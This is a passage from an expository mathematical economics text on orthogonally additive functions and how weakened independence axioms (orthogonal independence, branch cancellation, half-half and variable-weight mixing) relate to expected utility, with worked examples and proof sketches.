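With x = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and t = 4, for example, y can be (0, 2, 0), and the two vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (4, −2, 0). Applying the equation three times gives

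h(sx + tx) = h(sx + y) + h(tx − y) = h(sx) + h(y) + h(tx) + h(−y).

Since h is odd, h(y) and h(−y) cancel. So h is additive along each ray from the origin and, by continuity, h(tx) = t h(x). The components of x along the axes are orthogonal, so h(x) = x₁h(e₁) + … + xₙh(eₙ), where eᵢ has 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. So h(x) = v·x, with v = (h(e₁), …, h(eₙ)).

The two parts add up to c‖x‖² + v·x. Chambers and Echenique also describe which points are equally good on a sphere around any point w. With ‖x‖ fixed, the score at w + x is a constant plus (2cw + v)·x. So unless 2cw + v is zero, two points on the sphere are equally good exactly when they lie in the same flat slice perpendicular to that vector. Chambers and Echenique derive this without the formula, though they use a stronger-looking version of the axiom. They first show that every circle around w has two opposite points that are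 equally good. If one point is better than its opposite, rotating the pair half a turn swaps them, so by continuity the two are equally good somewhere in between.

### The history of orthogonally additive functions

Functions that satisfy this equation are called orthogonally additive. Sikorska (2015), in *Orthogonalities and functional equations*, traces their study to Pinsker in 1938. Pinsker's vectors were functions on an interval, and the inner product of x and y was the integral of x(t)y(t).

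Chambers and Echenique cite Sundaresan's *Orthogonality and nonlinear functionals on Banach spaces* (1972) for the solution. Sundaresan showed that the continuous solutions on Hilbert spaces, which have an inner product and may have infinitely many dimensions, take the same form, a multiple of ‖x‖² plus a linear term. He also studied spaces whose lengths do not come from an inner product. There, x is orthogonal to y if adding a multiple of y to x never makes it shorter, and the only continuous solutions are linear.

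The quadratic term disappears if length is city-block length, |x₁| + |x₂|. Under this definition, (1, 0) is orthogonal to both (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the equation must hold for more pairs. Splitting (2, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and then splitting (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives u(2, 1) = 2u(1, 0) + u(0, 1). Splitting (2, 1) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) gives u(2, 1) = u(2, 0) + u(0, 1). So u(2, 0) must be twice u(1, 0), whereas a quadratic term would quadruple.

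*Orthogonality and Nonlinear Functionals* (Gudder and Strawther, 1974) announced a more general theory based on axioms for orthogonality, and *Orthogonally Additive and Orthogonally Increasing Functions on Vector Spaces* (Gudder and Strawther, 1975) gave the proofs. Gudder and Strawther looked for a converse of Pythagoras' theorem, meaning conditions under which an orthogonally additive function must be a multiple of ‖x‖². It is enough that the function is never negative, or that it is both even and continuous along each line through the origin.

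Their referee also found a gap in Sundaresan's proof for odd functions. Sundaresan had used F(2ʳu) = 2ʳF(u) for every fraction r but had proved it only for whole numbers. Continuity can't extend the rule from whole powers of 2 to all positive numbers, because those powers are too far apart. The repair was to prove the same rule for powers of 3. Products of whole powers of 2 and 3 come arbitrarily close to every positive number, so continuity then completes the proof.

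Rätz showed that, without assuming continuity, every real-valued solution has the form L(‖x‖²) + h(x), where L and h are additive but may be very irregular. For example, an additive L can have L(1) = 1 and L(√2) = 0. Orthogonality alone splits the solution into two parts, and continuity only makes them smooth. Baron and Volkmann (1998), in *On orthogonally additive functions*, showed that the split is unique, with additive part f(x/2) − f(−x/2) and quadratic part 2[f(x/2) + f(−x/2)].

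Even with these results, the theorem about preferences still needs continuity, because its first stage uses continuity to obtain a score. Suppose someone compares options by their first entry, using the second only to break ties, then the third, and so on. Whether they prefer x to y depends only on x − y, so their ranking satisfies even the unrestricted additive axiom. But the ranking is not continuous, and no numerical score represents it.

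The solution also depends on which vectors are allowed. Rätz (1997), in *Orthogonally additive mappings on free inner product Z-modules*, solved the equation for vectors with whole-number entries. With two entries, one even solution is ½(x₁² + x₂²), plus ½ if x₁ is odd and minus ½ if x₂ is odd. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), although these vectors have the same length. The argument for the even part fails here because it uses half their sum, (½, ½), whose entries are not whole numbers. With three or more entries, every even real-valued solution is a multiple of ‖x‖².

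Sikorska describes how the equation also leads to the Maxwell-Boltzmann law for the velocities of molecules in an ideal gas. Physicists assume that the density of velocities is continuous, positive and even. Evenness removes the linear term from the logarithm of the density, which leaves a density of the form A exp(−a‖v‖²).

### A bound that removes the quadratic term

For monetary acts, monotonicity removes the quadratic term instead. Gudder and Strawther found another condition that does so, which limits how fast the function can grow. If f is orthogonally additive and there is a number M such that

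|f(x)| ≤ M‖x‖ for every x,

then f is linear. They did not need to assume continuity, because it follows from the bound.

Rätz gives a short proof. The even part g satisfies the same bound, because it is the average of f(x) and f(−x). Making x n times as long multiplies g(x) by n² but the bound only by n. So n²|g(x)| ≤ nM‖x‖, and dividing by n² gives |g(x)| ≤ M‖x‖/n for every n, so g(x) = 0. The remaining odd part is additive and bounded near the origin, so it is continuous and therefore linear.

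Even a very small quadratic term violates the bound when x is long enough, however large M is. If f(x) = 0.001‖x‖² and M = 10, the bound holds for x up to length 10,000 and fails beyond it.

The table collects the effects of the different conditions on a real-valued orthogonally additive function in two or more dimensions.

| Condition on f | Form of f |
|---|---|
| None | L(‖x‖²) + h(x), with L and h additive |
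| Continuous | c‖x‖² + v·x |
| Continuous and even | c‖x‖² |
| Never negative | c‖x‖², with c ≥ 0 |
| Never below some fixed number | Zero, or c‖x‖² + v·x with c > 0 |
| At most M‖x‖ in size | v·x |

Applied to preferences, the fifth condition allows only complete indifference and rankings with a worst point, where the score is lowest. The growth bound allows only linear rankings. Although the bound is a condition on the score, it does not depend on an arbitrary choice, because the orthogonally additive score for a given ranking is unique except for its unit, and changing the unit only changes the size of M.

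The bound removes the quadratic term only because x can be arbitrarily long. If no available vector is longer than R, then |c|‖x‖² is at most |c|R‖x‖. Every spherical score then satisfies the bound with M = |c|R + ‖v‖, whatever the value of c.

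## Orthogonal independence on bounded payoffs and on lotteries

Monotonicity removes the quadratic term only when the options range widely enough. Chambers and Echenique proved their theorem for all vectors of real numbers, but most bets have a largest possible gain and loss, and the probabilities in a lottery lie between 0 and 1. In both cases, a ranking can satisfy orthogonal independence and treat more money as better without being linear. The two counterexamples below are simple calculations, not published results. If a lottery's prizes can be any amount of money, however, the quadratic term disappears, and a theorem that Mononen proved for a different axiom in *Expected Utility Without Linearity* then leads to expected utility.

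### Acts with limited payoffs

Suppose that acts pay between $0 and $5 in each of three states, and that someone prefers whichever act is nearer to (10, 10, 10). Every payoff is below $10, so raising one moves the act closer to that point, and the ranking satisfies monotonicity. It also satisfies orthogonal independence, because the cancellation that proves the axiom for spherical scores involves only the four acts x, y, x + d and y + d, so it doesn't matter which other acts are available.

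Expanding the squared distance shows that this person maximises u(x₁) + u(x₂) + u(x₃), where u(m) = 20m − m². The table shows two shifts applied to x = (4, 0, 0) and y = (2, 2, 0).

| Shift d | d·(x − y) | Score of x + d | Score of y + d | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 64 | 72 | y |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 94 | 102 | y + d |
| (0, 3, 0) | −6 | 115 | 111 | x + d |

The orthogonal shift preserves the gap of 8. The other shift reverses the preference, which could not happen if the ranking were linear.

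If the three states are equally likely, this person is a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises until the payoff reaches $10. Their expected utility is 20μ − μ² − σ², where μ is the mean payoff and σ² is the variance. So when payoffs are bounded, orthogonal independence no longer implies risk neutrality.

But it no longer guarantees expected utility either. If the ideal point moves to (10, 20, 10), more money is still better in every state, but the utility of money in the second state becomes 40m − m². A payoff of $1 adds 39 to the score in the second state and 19 in the first, a ratio of about 2.05. A payoff of $5 adds 175 and 75, a ratio of about 2.33. Under expected utility, both ratios would equal the probability of the second state divided by that of the first. The axiom gives every state the same curvature c, so a curved score fits expected utility only if the chooser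 treats the states as equally likely.

For payoffs between 0 and M, whether a spherical score satisfies monotonicity depends only on how it changes at those two endpoints. When state i pays m, the score c‖x‖² + v·x rises at the rate vᵢ + 2cm. This rate is linear in m, so it is never negative if it is non-negative at m = 0 and m = M. An ideal point must therefore have every entry at M or above, and a worst point must have every entry at 0 or below. The ideal point (10, 10, 10) satisfies monotonicity for any maximum up to $10. If the maximum were $11, someone with this ideal point would turn down an extra dollar in a state that already paid $10.

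The quadratic term can also remain when only losses are limited. Suppose acts never lose money but can pay any positive amount. Then the preference "farther from (0, 0, 0) is better" satisfies both orthogonal independence and monotonicity. With equally likely states, it describes a risk-seeking person whose utility is the square of the payoff. Corollary 2 fails here because its proof for positive c relies on acts with very large losses.

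These examples don't settle whether a limited range also allows rankings that are not spherical at all, which Theorem 1 leaves open.

### Lotteries over three prizes

Now let the entries be the probabilities of the worst, middle and best prizes, and let the score be

V(p) = v·p + c‖p‖², with v = (0, 1, 2) and c = ¼.

The first term is an expected utility. The second rewards certainty, because ‖p‖² equals 1 for a sure prize and is lowest when all three prizes are equally likely. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) studies people who maximise expected utility minus a cost for complexity. One of its examples is the quadratic cost γ(1 − ‖p‖²), which gives the same ranking as V when γ = ¼ and the utilities are the same.

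V satisfies orthogonal independence for the same reason as before. For example, p = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) score 1.11 and 1.09. The shift d = (0.2, 0, −0.2) is orthogonal to p − q = (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2). Adding d to both lotteries gives (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which score 0.73 and 0.71, so the gap is still 0.02.

V also respects first-order stochastic dominance. Moving a probability ε from prize i to the next better prize j changes the score by

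ε[vⱼ − vᵢ + 2c(pⱼ − pᵢ + ε)].

The expression in round brackets is the old probability of j minus the new probability of i, so it lies between −1 and 1. The change is therefore always positive if neighbouring utilities differ by more than 2|c|. Here they differ by 1, and 2|c| is 0.5. A series of such moves can turn a lottery into any lottery that dominates it, so the dominating lottery always has the higher score.

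Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, prove a general version of this test. Near any given lottery, a smooth score behaves like an expected utility, and they call the utilities it assigns to prizes there local utilities. The score respects first-order dominance exactly when, at every lottery, the local utilities increase from worse prizes to better ones. For V, the local utility of prize i is vᵢ + 2cpᵢ. From worst prize to best, the local utilities are 0, 1.5 and 2 when the middle prize is certain, and 0.5, 1 and 2 when the worst prize is certain.

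Full independence fails, however:

| Lottery | Probabilities | v·p | ¼‖p‖² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure middle prize | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Even chance of best and worst | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Half-half mixture of the two | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 0.094 | 1.094 |

The chooser prefers the sure prize to the even chance. Mixing each half-and-half with the even chance turns the sure prize into the third lottery and leaves the even chance unchanged. Independence therefore requires the chooser to prefer the third lottery to the even chance, but the chooser ranks it lower. This places the third lottery below both of the lotteries it combines, which also violates betweenness.

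The additive form of the axiom fails on the same three lotteries. The step from the sure prize to the mixture and the step from the mixture to the even chance are both (0.25, −0.5, 0.25), but the first lowers the score and the second raises it. Orthogonal independence does not rule this out, because the second pair is the first pair shifted parallel to its own difference, not at a right angle to it.

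The indifference curves of V, drawn in an equilateral triangle, are arcs of circles centred at (7/3, 1/3, −5/3). This centre would mean a 233% chance of the worst prize, so it lies outside the set of options. As with the ideal point (10, 10, 10), nobody can choose it or go past it.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to these lotteries because the triangle is bounded and has only two dimensions, as the probabilities sum to one. Adding prizes raises the number of dimensions, but the same formula still gives a counterexample for any finite number of prizes if neighbouring utilities are far enough apart.

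A score of this kind can produce the usual Allais answers, so for lotteries over a few fixed prizes, orthogonal independence is compatible with the best-known violation of full independence. If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 10/11 and 1, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent in both choices. With c = 0.04, A (a 10% chance of $5 million) scores 0.1328 and B (an 11% chance of $1 million) scores 0.1322, so the chooser picks A over B. D (a sure $1 million) scores 0.949 and C (an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million) scores 0.941, so the chooser picks D over C. The score also respects dominance, because the smaller utility gap is 1/11, or about 0.091, which is more than 2c = 0.08.

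### Prizes that lie close together

The condition on neighbouring utilities becomes harder to meet as the prizes get closer together. Suppose prizes are whole dollars from $0 to $100 and utility runs from 0 to 1. There are 100 gaps between neighbouring utilities, so the smallest is at most 0.01, and |c| can be at most 0.005. If prizes are whole cents, there are 10,000 gaps and the limit on |c| falls to 0.00005.

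Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, finds a similar conflict between dominance and a different complexity cost. If all pairs of prizes seem equally different to the chooser, this cost is λ times one minus the largest probability. Moving a small probability ε from a sure prize to the next better one adds ε times the utility gap between them to the score and subtracts ελ. Dominance therefore requires a gap of at least λ, compared with 2|c| for the quadratic score.

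If prizes can be any amount in an interval, no gap is large enough. Suppose c is positive, and compare a sure $20 with an even chance of $20 and slightly more than $20. The second lottery dominates the first. But ‖p‖² drops from 1 to ½, so the score loses c/2, however small the extra amount is. Expected utility rises by half the difference between the utilities of the two prizes. If utility is continuous at $20, a small enough extra amount makes this gain less than c/2, and the chooser prefers the sure $20.

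If c is negative, an even chance of $20 or slightly less instead gets |c|/2 more from the second term than a sure $20 does. The chooser therefore prefers the gamble, even though the sure $20 dominates it.

Any c other than zero therefore breaks dominance. The argument works even if utility is not continuous everywhere. Dominance between sure amounts means that utility never falls as the amount rises, and such a function is continuous at all but countably many amounts. If utility is not continuous at $20, an amount where it is continuous can be used instead.

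Real money comes in cents, so the quadratic term could remain, but it would be too small to matter much. With c at its limit of 0.00005, the largest possible bonus for certainty would be worth less than one cent to someone whose utility is linear between $0 and $100.

### Mononen's restricted branch cancellation

Removing c from a quadratic score does not by itself show that orthogonal independence leads to expected utility. Theorem 1 doesn't cover lotteries, so some rankings of lotteries that satisfy the axiom might be neither linear nor quadratic. Mononen's theorem rules out such rankings, although Mononen proved it to distinguish two versions of prospect theory.

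Mononen's axiom concerns lotteries with the same probability tree, meaning that they attach the same list of probabilities to different prizes. Within each lottery, the prizes must be distinct. A lottery that gives $10 with 40% probability, $40 with 40% and $0 with 20% has the same tree as one that gives $20 with 40%, $25 with 40% and $0 with 20%. If someone prefers the first, the axiom requires that they still prefer it when both lotteries pay $100 instead of $0.

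In general, let δₓ be the lottery that gives x for certain. **Restricted branch cancellation** requires that if P and Q have the same tree, and neither x nor y is a prize in P or Q, then for every α strictly between 0 and 1,

αP + (1−α)δₓ ≽ αQ + (1−α)δₓ exactly when αP + (1−α)δ_y ≽ αQ + (1−α)δ_y.

This is much weaker than full independence. It doesn't apply to lotteries with different trees, and the shared prize must differ from all the others both before and after the change. It also doesn't link the comparison of the two mixtures to the comparison of P and Q on their own. With only three possible prizes, it requires nothing, because only one prize remains besides x and y, so P and Q are the same.

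Mononen considers lotteries with finitely many prizes from an open interval of money amounts. Theorem 1 of the paper uses restricted branch cancellation and three other axioms:

- **Weak order and monotonicity:** the ranking is complete and transitive, and a larger sure amount is strictly better than a smaller one.
- **Prize shift continuity:** if P ≻ Q, then P is still strictly better after some small cut to all of its prizes and some small increase to all the prizes in Q.
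- **First-order stochastic dominance:** if P dominates Q, then P ≽ Q.

A ranking satisfies all four exactly when it ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some continuous and strictly increasing utility function.

Theorem 2 replaces the last two of these axioms with a stronger form of continuity. **Weak convergence continuity** requires that if a sequence of lotteries converges to P and each of them is at least as good as Q, then P ≽ Q, and if each is at least as bad as Q, then Q ≽ P. Lotteries converge to P in this sense when their chance of paying at most z approaches P's chance, for every z that is not a prize in P. An even chance of $20 and $20 + ε therefore converges to a sure $20 as ε approaches zero. The quadratic score violates this axiom unless c is zero, because ‖p‖² is ½ whenever the two prizes differ but 1 when they are equal.

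Theorem 2 also yields expected utility, but utility must now be bounded. If it were unbounded, each lottery in a sequence could pay $20 except for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If the prize's utility grew faster than its probability shrank, the expected utilities would rise without limit while the lotteries converged to a sure $20.

Mononen points out that continuity can have a good deal of content that an experiment could test, although economists usually treat it as a technical assumption with none. Someone who satisfies restricted branch cancellation but violates independence must also violate weak convergence continuity.

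Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), for example, scores a lottery by adding up w(P(x))u(x) for each prize x, where w turns probabilities into decision weights. If two lotteries give a prize the same probability, that prize adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels. But suppose that w(1) = 1, w(½) = 0.4 and u(x) = x. A sure $100 then scores 100, and an even chance of $100 or $101 scores only 80.4, so the chooser prefers the sure $100 even though the other lottery dominates it.

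The 1992 version of prospect theory, cumulative prospect theory, avoids this by making a prize's weight depend on its rank among the other prizes. Replacing a shared $0 with a shared $100 changes those ranks, so the theory violates restricted branch cancellation unless it reduces to expected utility. Bernheim and Sprenger tested the two versions by changing a shared prize in this way.

The axiom also excludes complexity costs that depend on how far apart the prizes are. Principi's general cost is λ times the average distance between the lottery's prizes and the single outcome that best approximates the lottery. For money, the average distance can be measured from the median. The cost doesn't jump when a prize splits into two nearly equal ones, so it can be compatible with dominance even when prizes can take any value in an interval.

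For example, suppose each lottery has three equally likely prizes, and someone maximises twice the mean prize minus the average distance from the median. They prefer {$0, $4, $11.50} to {$0, $5, $9}, with scores of 6.5 and 6.33. If the shared prize rises from $0 to $7, the scores become 12.5 and 12.67 and the preference reverses. The $7 lies between the other two prizes in each lottery, so it no longer widens the spread of either, and the narrower gap between $5 and $9 matters more in the comparison.

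### How the proof works

Mononen's proof treats the branches of a probability tree like the states of the world in a choice between acts. The prizes then form a vector with one entry per branch, and methods for additive scores apply to it.

The first step shows that dominance rules out jumps. Suppose lotteries P₁, P₂, … share a tree and their prizes approach those of P. Suppose also that each Pₙ is at least as good as Q but P is strictly worse than Q. By prize shift continuity, P is still worse than Q after a small increase in all its prizes. But the increased version of P dominates Pₙ once n is large enough, so it is at least as good as Pₙ and hence at least as good as Q, which is a contradiction. The argument also works if two prizes merge in the limit, which is where the quadratic score jumps. Under the axioms of Theorem 2, weak convergence continuity gives the same result directly.

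The second step concerns lotteries with 2ⁿ equally likely branches. Restricted branch cancellation makes the ranking separable across these branches, and continuity extends this to lotteries that repeat a prize. Much of Mononen's appendix shows that raising any one prize is a strict improvement, so every branch is essential. The same kind of theorem that Chambers and Echenique use then gives an additive score when there are four or more branches. Every branch has the same utility function because swapping the prizes on two equally likely branches gives the same lottery.

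The third step links trees of different sizes. An even chance of $10 and $30 is the same lottery as four equally likely branches that pay $10, $10, $30 and $30. Two branches of the larger tree that pay the same prize must therefore contribute as much as one branch of the smaller tree that pays it. Once the zero and unit of utility are fixed, a prize has twice the utility on a branch with probability ½ as on a branch with probability ¼, and other probabilities scale the same way. This makes the score linear in probability without a separate axiom for linearity. Linking the trees also gives an additive score for two branches, where separability alone is too weak to give one.

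The last step extends the result to probabilities such as ⅓. For example, a lottery might pay $30 with probability ⅓ and $10 otherwise. A lottery with 1,024 equally likely branches is slightly worse than this one if 341 branches pay $30 and the rest pay $10, and slightly better if 342 pay $30. By dominance, the original ranks between the two. Using more branches brings their expected utilities as close together as one likes, and prize shift continuity then determines where the original ranks. The proof of Theorem 2 instead uses a converging sequence of such lotteries.

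### From orthogonal independence to expected utility

Restricted branch cancellation is a special case of orthogonal independence. Replacing x with y in both mixtures adds (1−α)(δ_y − δₓ) to each of them, and the difference between the mixtures is α(P − Q). The inner product of these two vectors is

α(1−α)(δ_y − δₓ)·(P − Q) = 0,

because P and Q both give x and y a probability of zero. The sum has only finitely many non-zero terms, since each lottery has finitely many prizes. The calculation never uses the condition that P and Q have the same tree, so orthogonal independence implies a stronger version of branch cancellation without that condition.

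So a ranking of money lotteries that satisfies orthogonal independence and the other axioms of either of Mononen's theorems must be an expected-utility ranking. The converse also holds, because expected utility satisfies full independence. Mononen's paper doesn't discuss orthogonality, and Chambers and Echenique don't consider lotteries over a continuous range of prizes, so neither paper states this result. It follows from Mononen's theorems and the calculation above.

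Unlike the theorem for monetary acts, this result allows any attitude to risk, because the utility of money can be any continuous and strictly increasing function.

The proof uses only a few of the orthogonal shifts, those that replace one shared prize with another. These shifts are orthogonal to P − Q because they involve prizes other than those in P and Q. The proof does not use the orthogonal shifts that change the probabilities of prizes in P and Q.

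Dominance between lotteries with different trees is essential if continuity is also limited to a single tree. Dong and Mononen keep branch cancellation, in the version without the same-tree condition, but require dominance only between lotteries with the same tree. They also require continuity in the prizes of a fixed tree and continuity in the mixture weights. One more axiom says that adding the same new prize to two lotteries with the same tree can't reverse their ranking. A ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when it has a score of the form

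expected utility − a cost that depends only on the tree.

The cost cancels whenever two lotteries have the same tree, so nothing limits its size. The quadratic score satisfies all of these axioms and orthogonal independence for any value of c. *An Axiomatization of Prospect Theory* (Mononen, 2025) also obtains a separate term for the tree from branch cancellation without full dominance.

Orthogonal independence does exclude some of the penalties that branch cancellation allows, such as entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which also measures how evenly a lottery spreads its probability. Suppose the utilities of three prizes are 0, 1 and 3, and the chooser subtracts entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, from expected utility. Of the earlier lotteries, p = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.25 and q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.35, so the chooser prefers q. Adding the orthogonal shift (0.2, 0, −0.2) to both changes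 their scores to −0.07 and −0.15, so the chooser now prefers the shifted p.

Dong and Mononen apply their model to insurance deductibles, where two branches can merge in practice. Suppose a driver has a 7% chance of a $500 loss and a 3% chance of a $2,000 loss. With a $501 deductible, the driver pays $500 after the smaller loss and $501 after the larger one. With a $500 deductible, they pay $500 after either loss. Under the quadratic cost, merging the two branches raises the score by 2γ × 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.0042γ, in addition to any effect of the dollar and the premium. This gain would be just as large if the deductible fell to $500 from $500.01, so for a small enough reduction the driver would accept a premium increase larger than the most the reduction could save them.

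## Other restricted forms that are as strong as full independence

For money lotteries, orthogonal independence leads to expected utility because dominance and continuity cover the cases it leaves out. Several restrictions that don't involve orthogonality work similarly. Some limit the mixture weight or the lottery mixed in, and others limit how two acts vary together.

### Mixing half and half

Herstein and Milnor's axiom of 1953 applies only to equally good lotteries, and only at the weight ½:

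if F ~ G, then ½F + ½H ~ ½G + ½H for every H.

The theorem's other two assumptions are weak order and mixture continuity, the continuity condition given earlier for the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem (Qin and Shubik, 2015). Together, the theorem's assumptions imply a linear utility, which for lotteries means expected utility. Herstein and Milnor wanted a continuity axiom that refers only to mixing, so that they would not need to define when two lotteries are close (Denti, *Expected utility*, lecture notes, 2015).

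In a 2024 paper with the same main title, *Expected utility*, Ozbek shows how the axiom extends from ½ to other weights. Suppose that F ~ G and F′ ~ G′. Using the axiom twice gives

½F + ½F′ ~ ½G + ½F′ ~ ½G + ½G′,

so averaging two pairs of equally good lotteries gives another such pair. Now consider the weight ¾. The mixture ¾F + ¼H is halfway between F and ½F + ½H. Each of these is as good as its counterpart with G in place of F, so ¾F + ¼H ~ ¾G + ¼H. More halving gives ⅝, ⅞ and eventually every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.

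Such fractions come arbitrarily close to every weight, but without continuity, independence can still fail at the remaining weights. In one of Ozbek's examples, a person ranks lotteries over three prizes by expected utility. Two lotteries with the same expected utility are equally good if their chances of the middle prize differ by a rational number. Otherwise, a fixed rule makes one of them better. Half of a rational number is rational, so these preferences satisfy Herstein and Milnor's axiom. But suppose that F and G are equally good and their chances of the middle prize differ by 0.2. Mixing each with H at the weight 1/√2 changes the difference to 0.2/√2, which is irrational. The mixtures are therefore not equally good, and full independence fails.

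Ozbek rules out this case with **solvability**, which requires every lottery to be exactly as good as some lottery over only the best and worst prizes. For finitely many prizes, a weak order has an expected-utility representation exactly when it satisfies Herstein and Milnor's axiom, solvability and strict first-order dominance, which requires a dominating lottery to be strictly better than the one it dominates.

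The proof can use the earlier holiday example, in which Rome is as good as a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village. In a lottery with a ½ chance of Rome, ¼ of Paris and ¼ of the village, the axiom lets us replace Rome with that gamble because Rome has probability ½. The lottery is therefore as good as a ½ × 0.7 + ¼ = 60% chance of Paris and a 40% chance of the village. Every lottery whose probabilities have a power of 2 as denominator reduces to its expected utility in the same way.

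Any other lottery can be rounded down to a slightly worse one of this kind, or up to a slightly better one, as in Mononen's proof. If F has a higher expected utility than G, the rounded-down F still has a higher expected utility than the rounded-up G when the rounding is fine enough. Dominance then implies that F is better than G.

That leaves lotteries with equal expected utility, the ones the tie-breaking rule affects. By solvability, F is as good as some chance k of the best prize. If k differed from F's expected utility, either F or that chance of the best prize would be strictly better, so k must equal F's expected utility. Two lotteries with the same expected utility are therefore as good as the same chance of the best prize, and so as good as each other.

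Ozbek's printed proof that a lottery with higher expected utility is better contains a mistake. Ozbek mixes each of the two lotteries with a middle prize, or with something equally good, and treats the mixture as exactly as good as the original lottery. If the original lottery is Paris for certain, Paris would then be as good as a gamble between Paris and Rome, which violates dominance. The theorem is still correct, because the rounding argument reaches the same conclusion without this step.

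### A weight that varies from case to case

Segal doesn't fix the weight at all. His axiom requires that if F ~ G, then for every H there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 for which

αF + (1−α)H ~ αG + (1−α)H.

The weight can differ for each F, G and H, so no finite set of choices can refute the axiom by itself. Segal nevertheless derives full independence from it, together with weak order, mixture continuity and strict dominance, for lotteries over money amounts between zero and some maximum.

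Without mixture continuity, Segal's axiom and strict dominance do not imply full independence. Ozbek's tie-breaking preferences satisfy strict dominance, and they satisfy Segal's axiom because the weight ½ always works, but they violate full independence.

Segal's proof goes by way of betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them.

The axiom implies that if F ~ G, every mixture of F and G is as good as F. Setting H = G in the axiom shows that some mixture of F and G is as good as both. Suppose that another mixture, D, is not. By continuity, there is a nearest point to D on the way to F that is as good as F, and another on the way to G. These two points are equally good, so by the axiom some point strictly between them is as good as they are. That point is closer to D than one of the two nearest points, which is a contradiction.

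**Extending the segment.** Suppose that F ~ G, and that H lies on the line through them, beyond F. If H is worse than G, some lottery H′ between H and the best prize is as good as G. By the previous step, so is every lottery between H′ and G. The line from F to the best prize crosses the segment from H′ to G at a lottery that dominates F but is only as good as F, which contradicts strict dominance. If H is better than G, the same argument works with the worst prize. H is therefore as good as G.

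In a probability triangle, the indifference curves are therefore straight lines that run from edge to edge, and if F ≻ G, each step along the line from G to F is an improvement.

Straight lines don't have to be parallel, however. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the worst, middle and best prizes, and let the score be

(½p₂ + 2p₃) / (p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃).

This is an example of weighted utility, a theory that satisfies betweenness but not independence. The middle prize for certain scores ½, and so does a lottery that gives the best prize with probability ⅓ and the worst otherwise. Mixing each with the worst prize, with weight α on the original option, gives scores of α/2 and 2α/(3 + α). The second is larger for every α between 0 and 1, so no such mixture keeps the two equally good, and this score violates Segal's axiom.

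**Making the lines parallel.** Let F ~ G ≻ H. By the axiom, we can mix F with H and G with H, using the same weight on F and G, to get equally good mixtures F₁ and G₁. The line through F₁ and G₁ is parallel to the line through F and G but closer to H. Applying the axiom to F₁, G₁ and H gives another parallel line that is closer still. These lines come as close to H as one likes, because if the weights stopped at some positive limit, the mixtures at that limit would be equally good by continuity, and the axiom would then give a smaller one.

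Now suppose that at some weight the two mixtures with H are not equally good. Then the mixture of F with H is as good as a mixture of G with H at a different weight, and the line through these two lotteries is not parallel to FG. Repeating the argument from this line gives a second family of parallel indifference lines, which also come arbitrarily close to H.

Two lines very close to H, one from each family, have different slopes, so they cross near H. If H is inside a larger probability triangle that contains F and G, the lines cross inside that triangle, so all the lotteries on both lines are equally good. But the two lines meet the segment HF or the segment HG at different points, and these can't be equally good because lotteries improve with each step away from H. This contradiction shows that every weight works. If H is on the edge of the triangle, Segal first approximates it by lotteries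 in the interior.

The axiom does not cover strict preferences, but it follows that mixing preserves them. If F ≻ G ≻ H, then some mixture F\* of F and H is as good as G. A mixture of F and H is always better than a mixture of F\* and H with the same weights, which is as good as the corresponding mixture of G and H.

### Mixing with the best and worst prizes

Other theorems allow every weight but limit the lottery H. Meng, Webb and Zank (2024), in *Mixture Independence Foundations for Expected Utility*, replace full independence with four of its consequences, none of which follows from the others:

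- **Monotonicity:** for a transitive ranking, this is equivalent to respecting first-order stochastic dominance.
- **Mixing with the best prize:** independence holds when H is the best prize for certain.
- **Mixing with the worst prize:** independence holds when H is the worst prize for certain.
- **Rank-dependent separability:** this resembles a version of the sure-thing principle that applies only to acts that rank the states in the same order.

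Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, these conditions characterise expected utility. If the chooser violates only rank-dependent separability, expected utility still holds for lotteries over any three prizes that include the best and the worst, as long as those two have positive probability.

A short calculation shows why three prizes are a special case. Let b be the best prize and w the worst. Mixing F with w, at weight α, gives the same lottery as mixing F′ with b, where

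F′ = F − ((1−α)/α)(b − w).

Moving the same probability from the best prize, b, to the worst, w, turns F into F′ and G into G′. As long as F′ and G′ are still lotteries, the two mixing conditions imply that they are ranked the same way as F and G. This is the additive form of independence for shifts along b − w.

With only one prize between b and w, this is almost enough. Suppose that a 40% chance of Rome is as good as a 28% chance of Paris, with the village otherwise. By the additive property, the two lotteries remain equally good if the same extra chance of Paris is added to both. Mixing with the village then makes a 20% chance of Rome as good as a 14% chance of Paris, and other weights scale both chances in the same way. Each percentage point of Rome is therefore always worth 0.7 points of Paris, so preferences follow expected utility.

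With two middle prizes, mixing with b or w scales both of their probabilities together, so it never tests how they combine. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the low, high and best prizes, and let the score be

0.3p₁ + 0.6p₂ + p₃ + 0.1 min(p₁, p₂).

This score respects dominance. Mixing a lottery with w multiplies its score by α, and mixing it with b multiplies the score by α and adds 1 − α, so the chooser satisfies both mixing conditions. But full independence fails. The low prize for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best prize, since both score 0.3, but mixing each half-and-half with the high prize gives different scores, 0.5 and 0.45. The ranking meets all the other conditions of Meng and colleagues' theorem, so it must violate rank-dependent separability.

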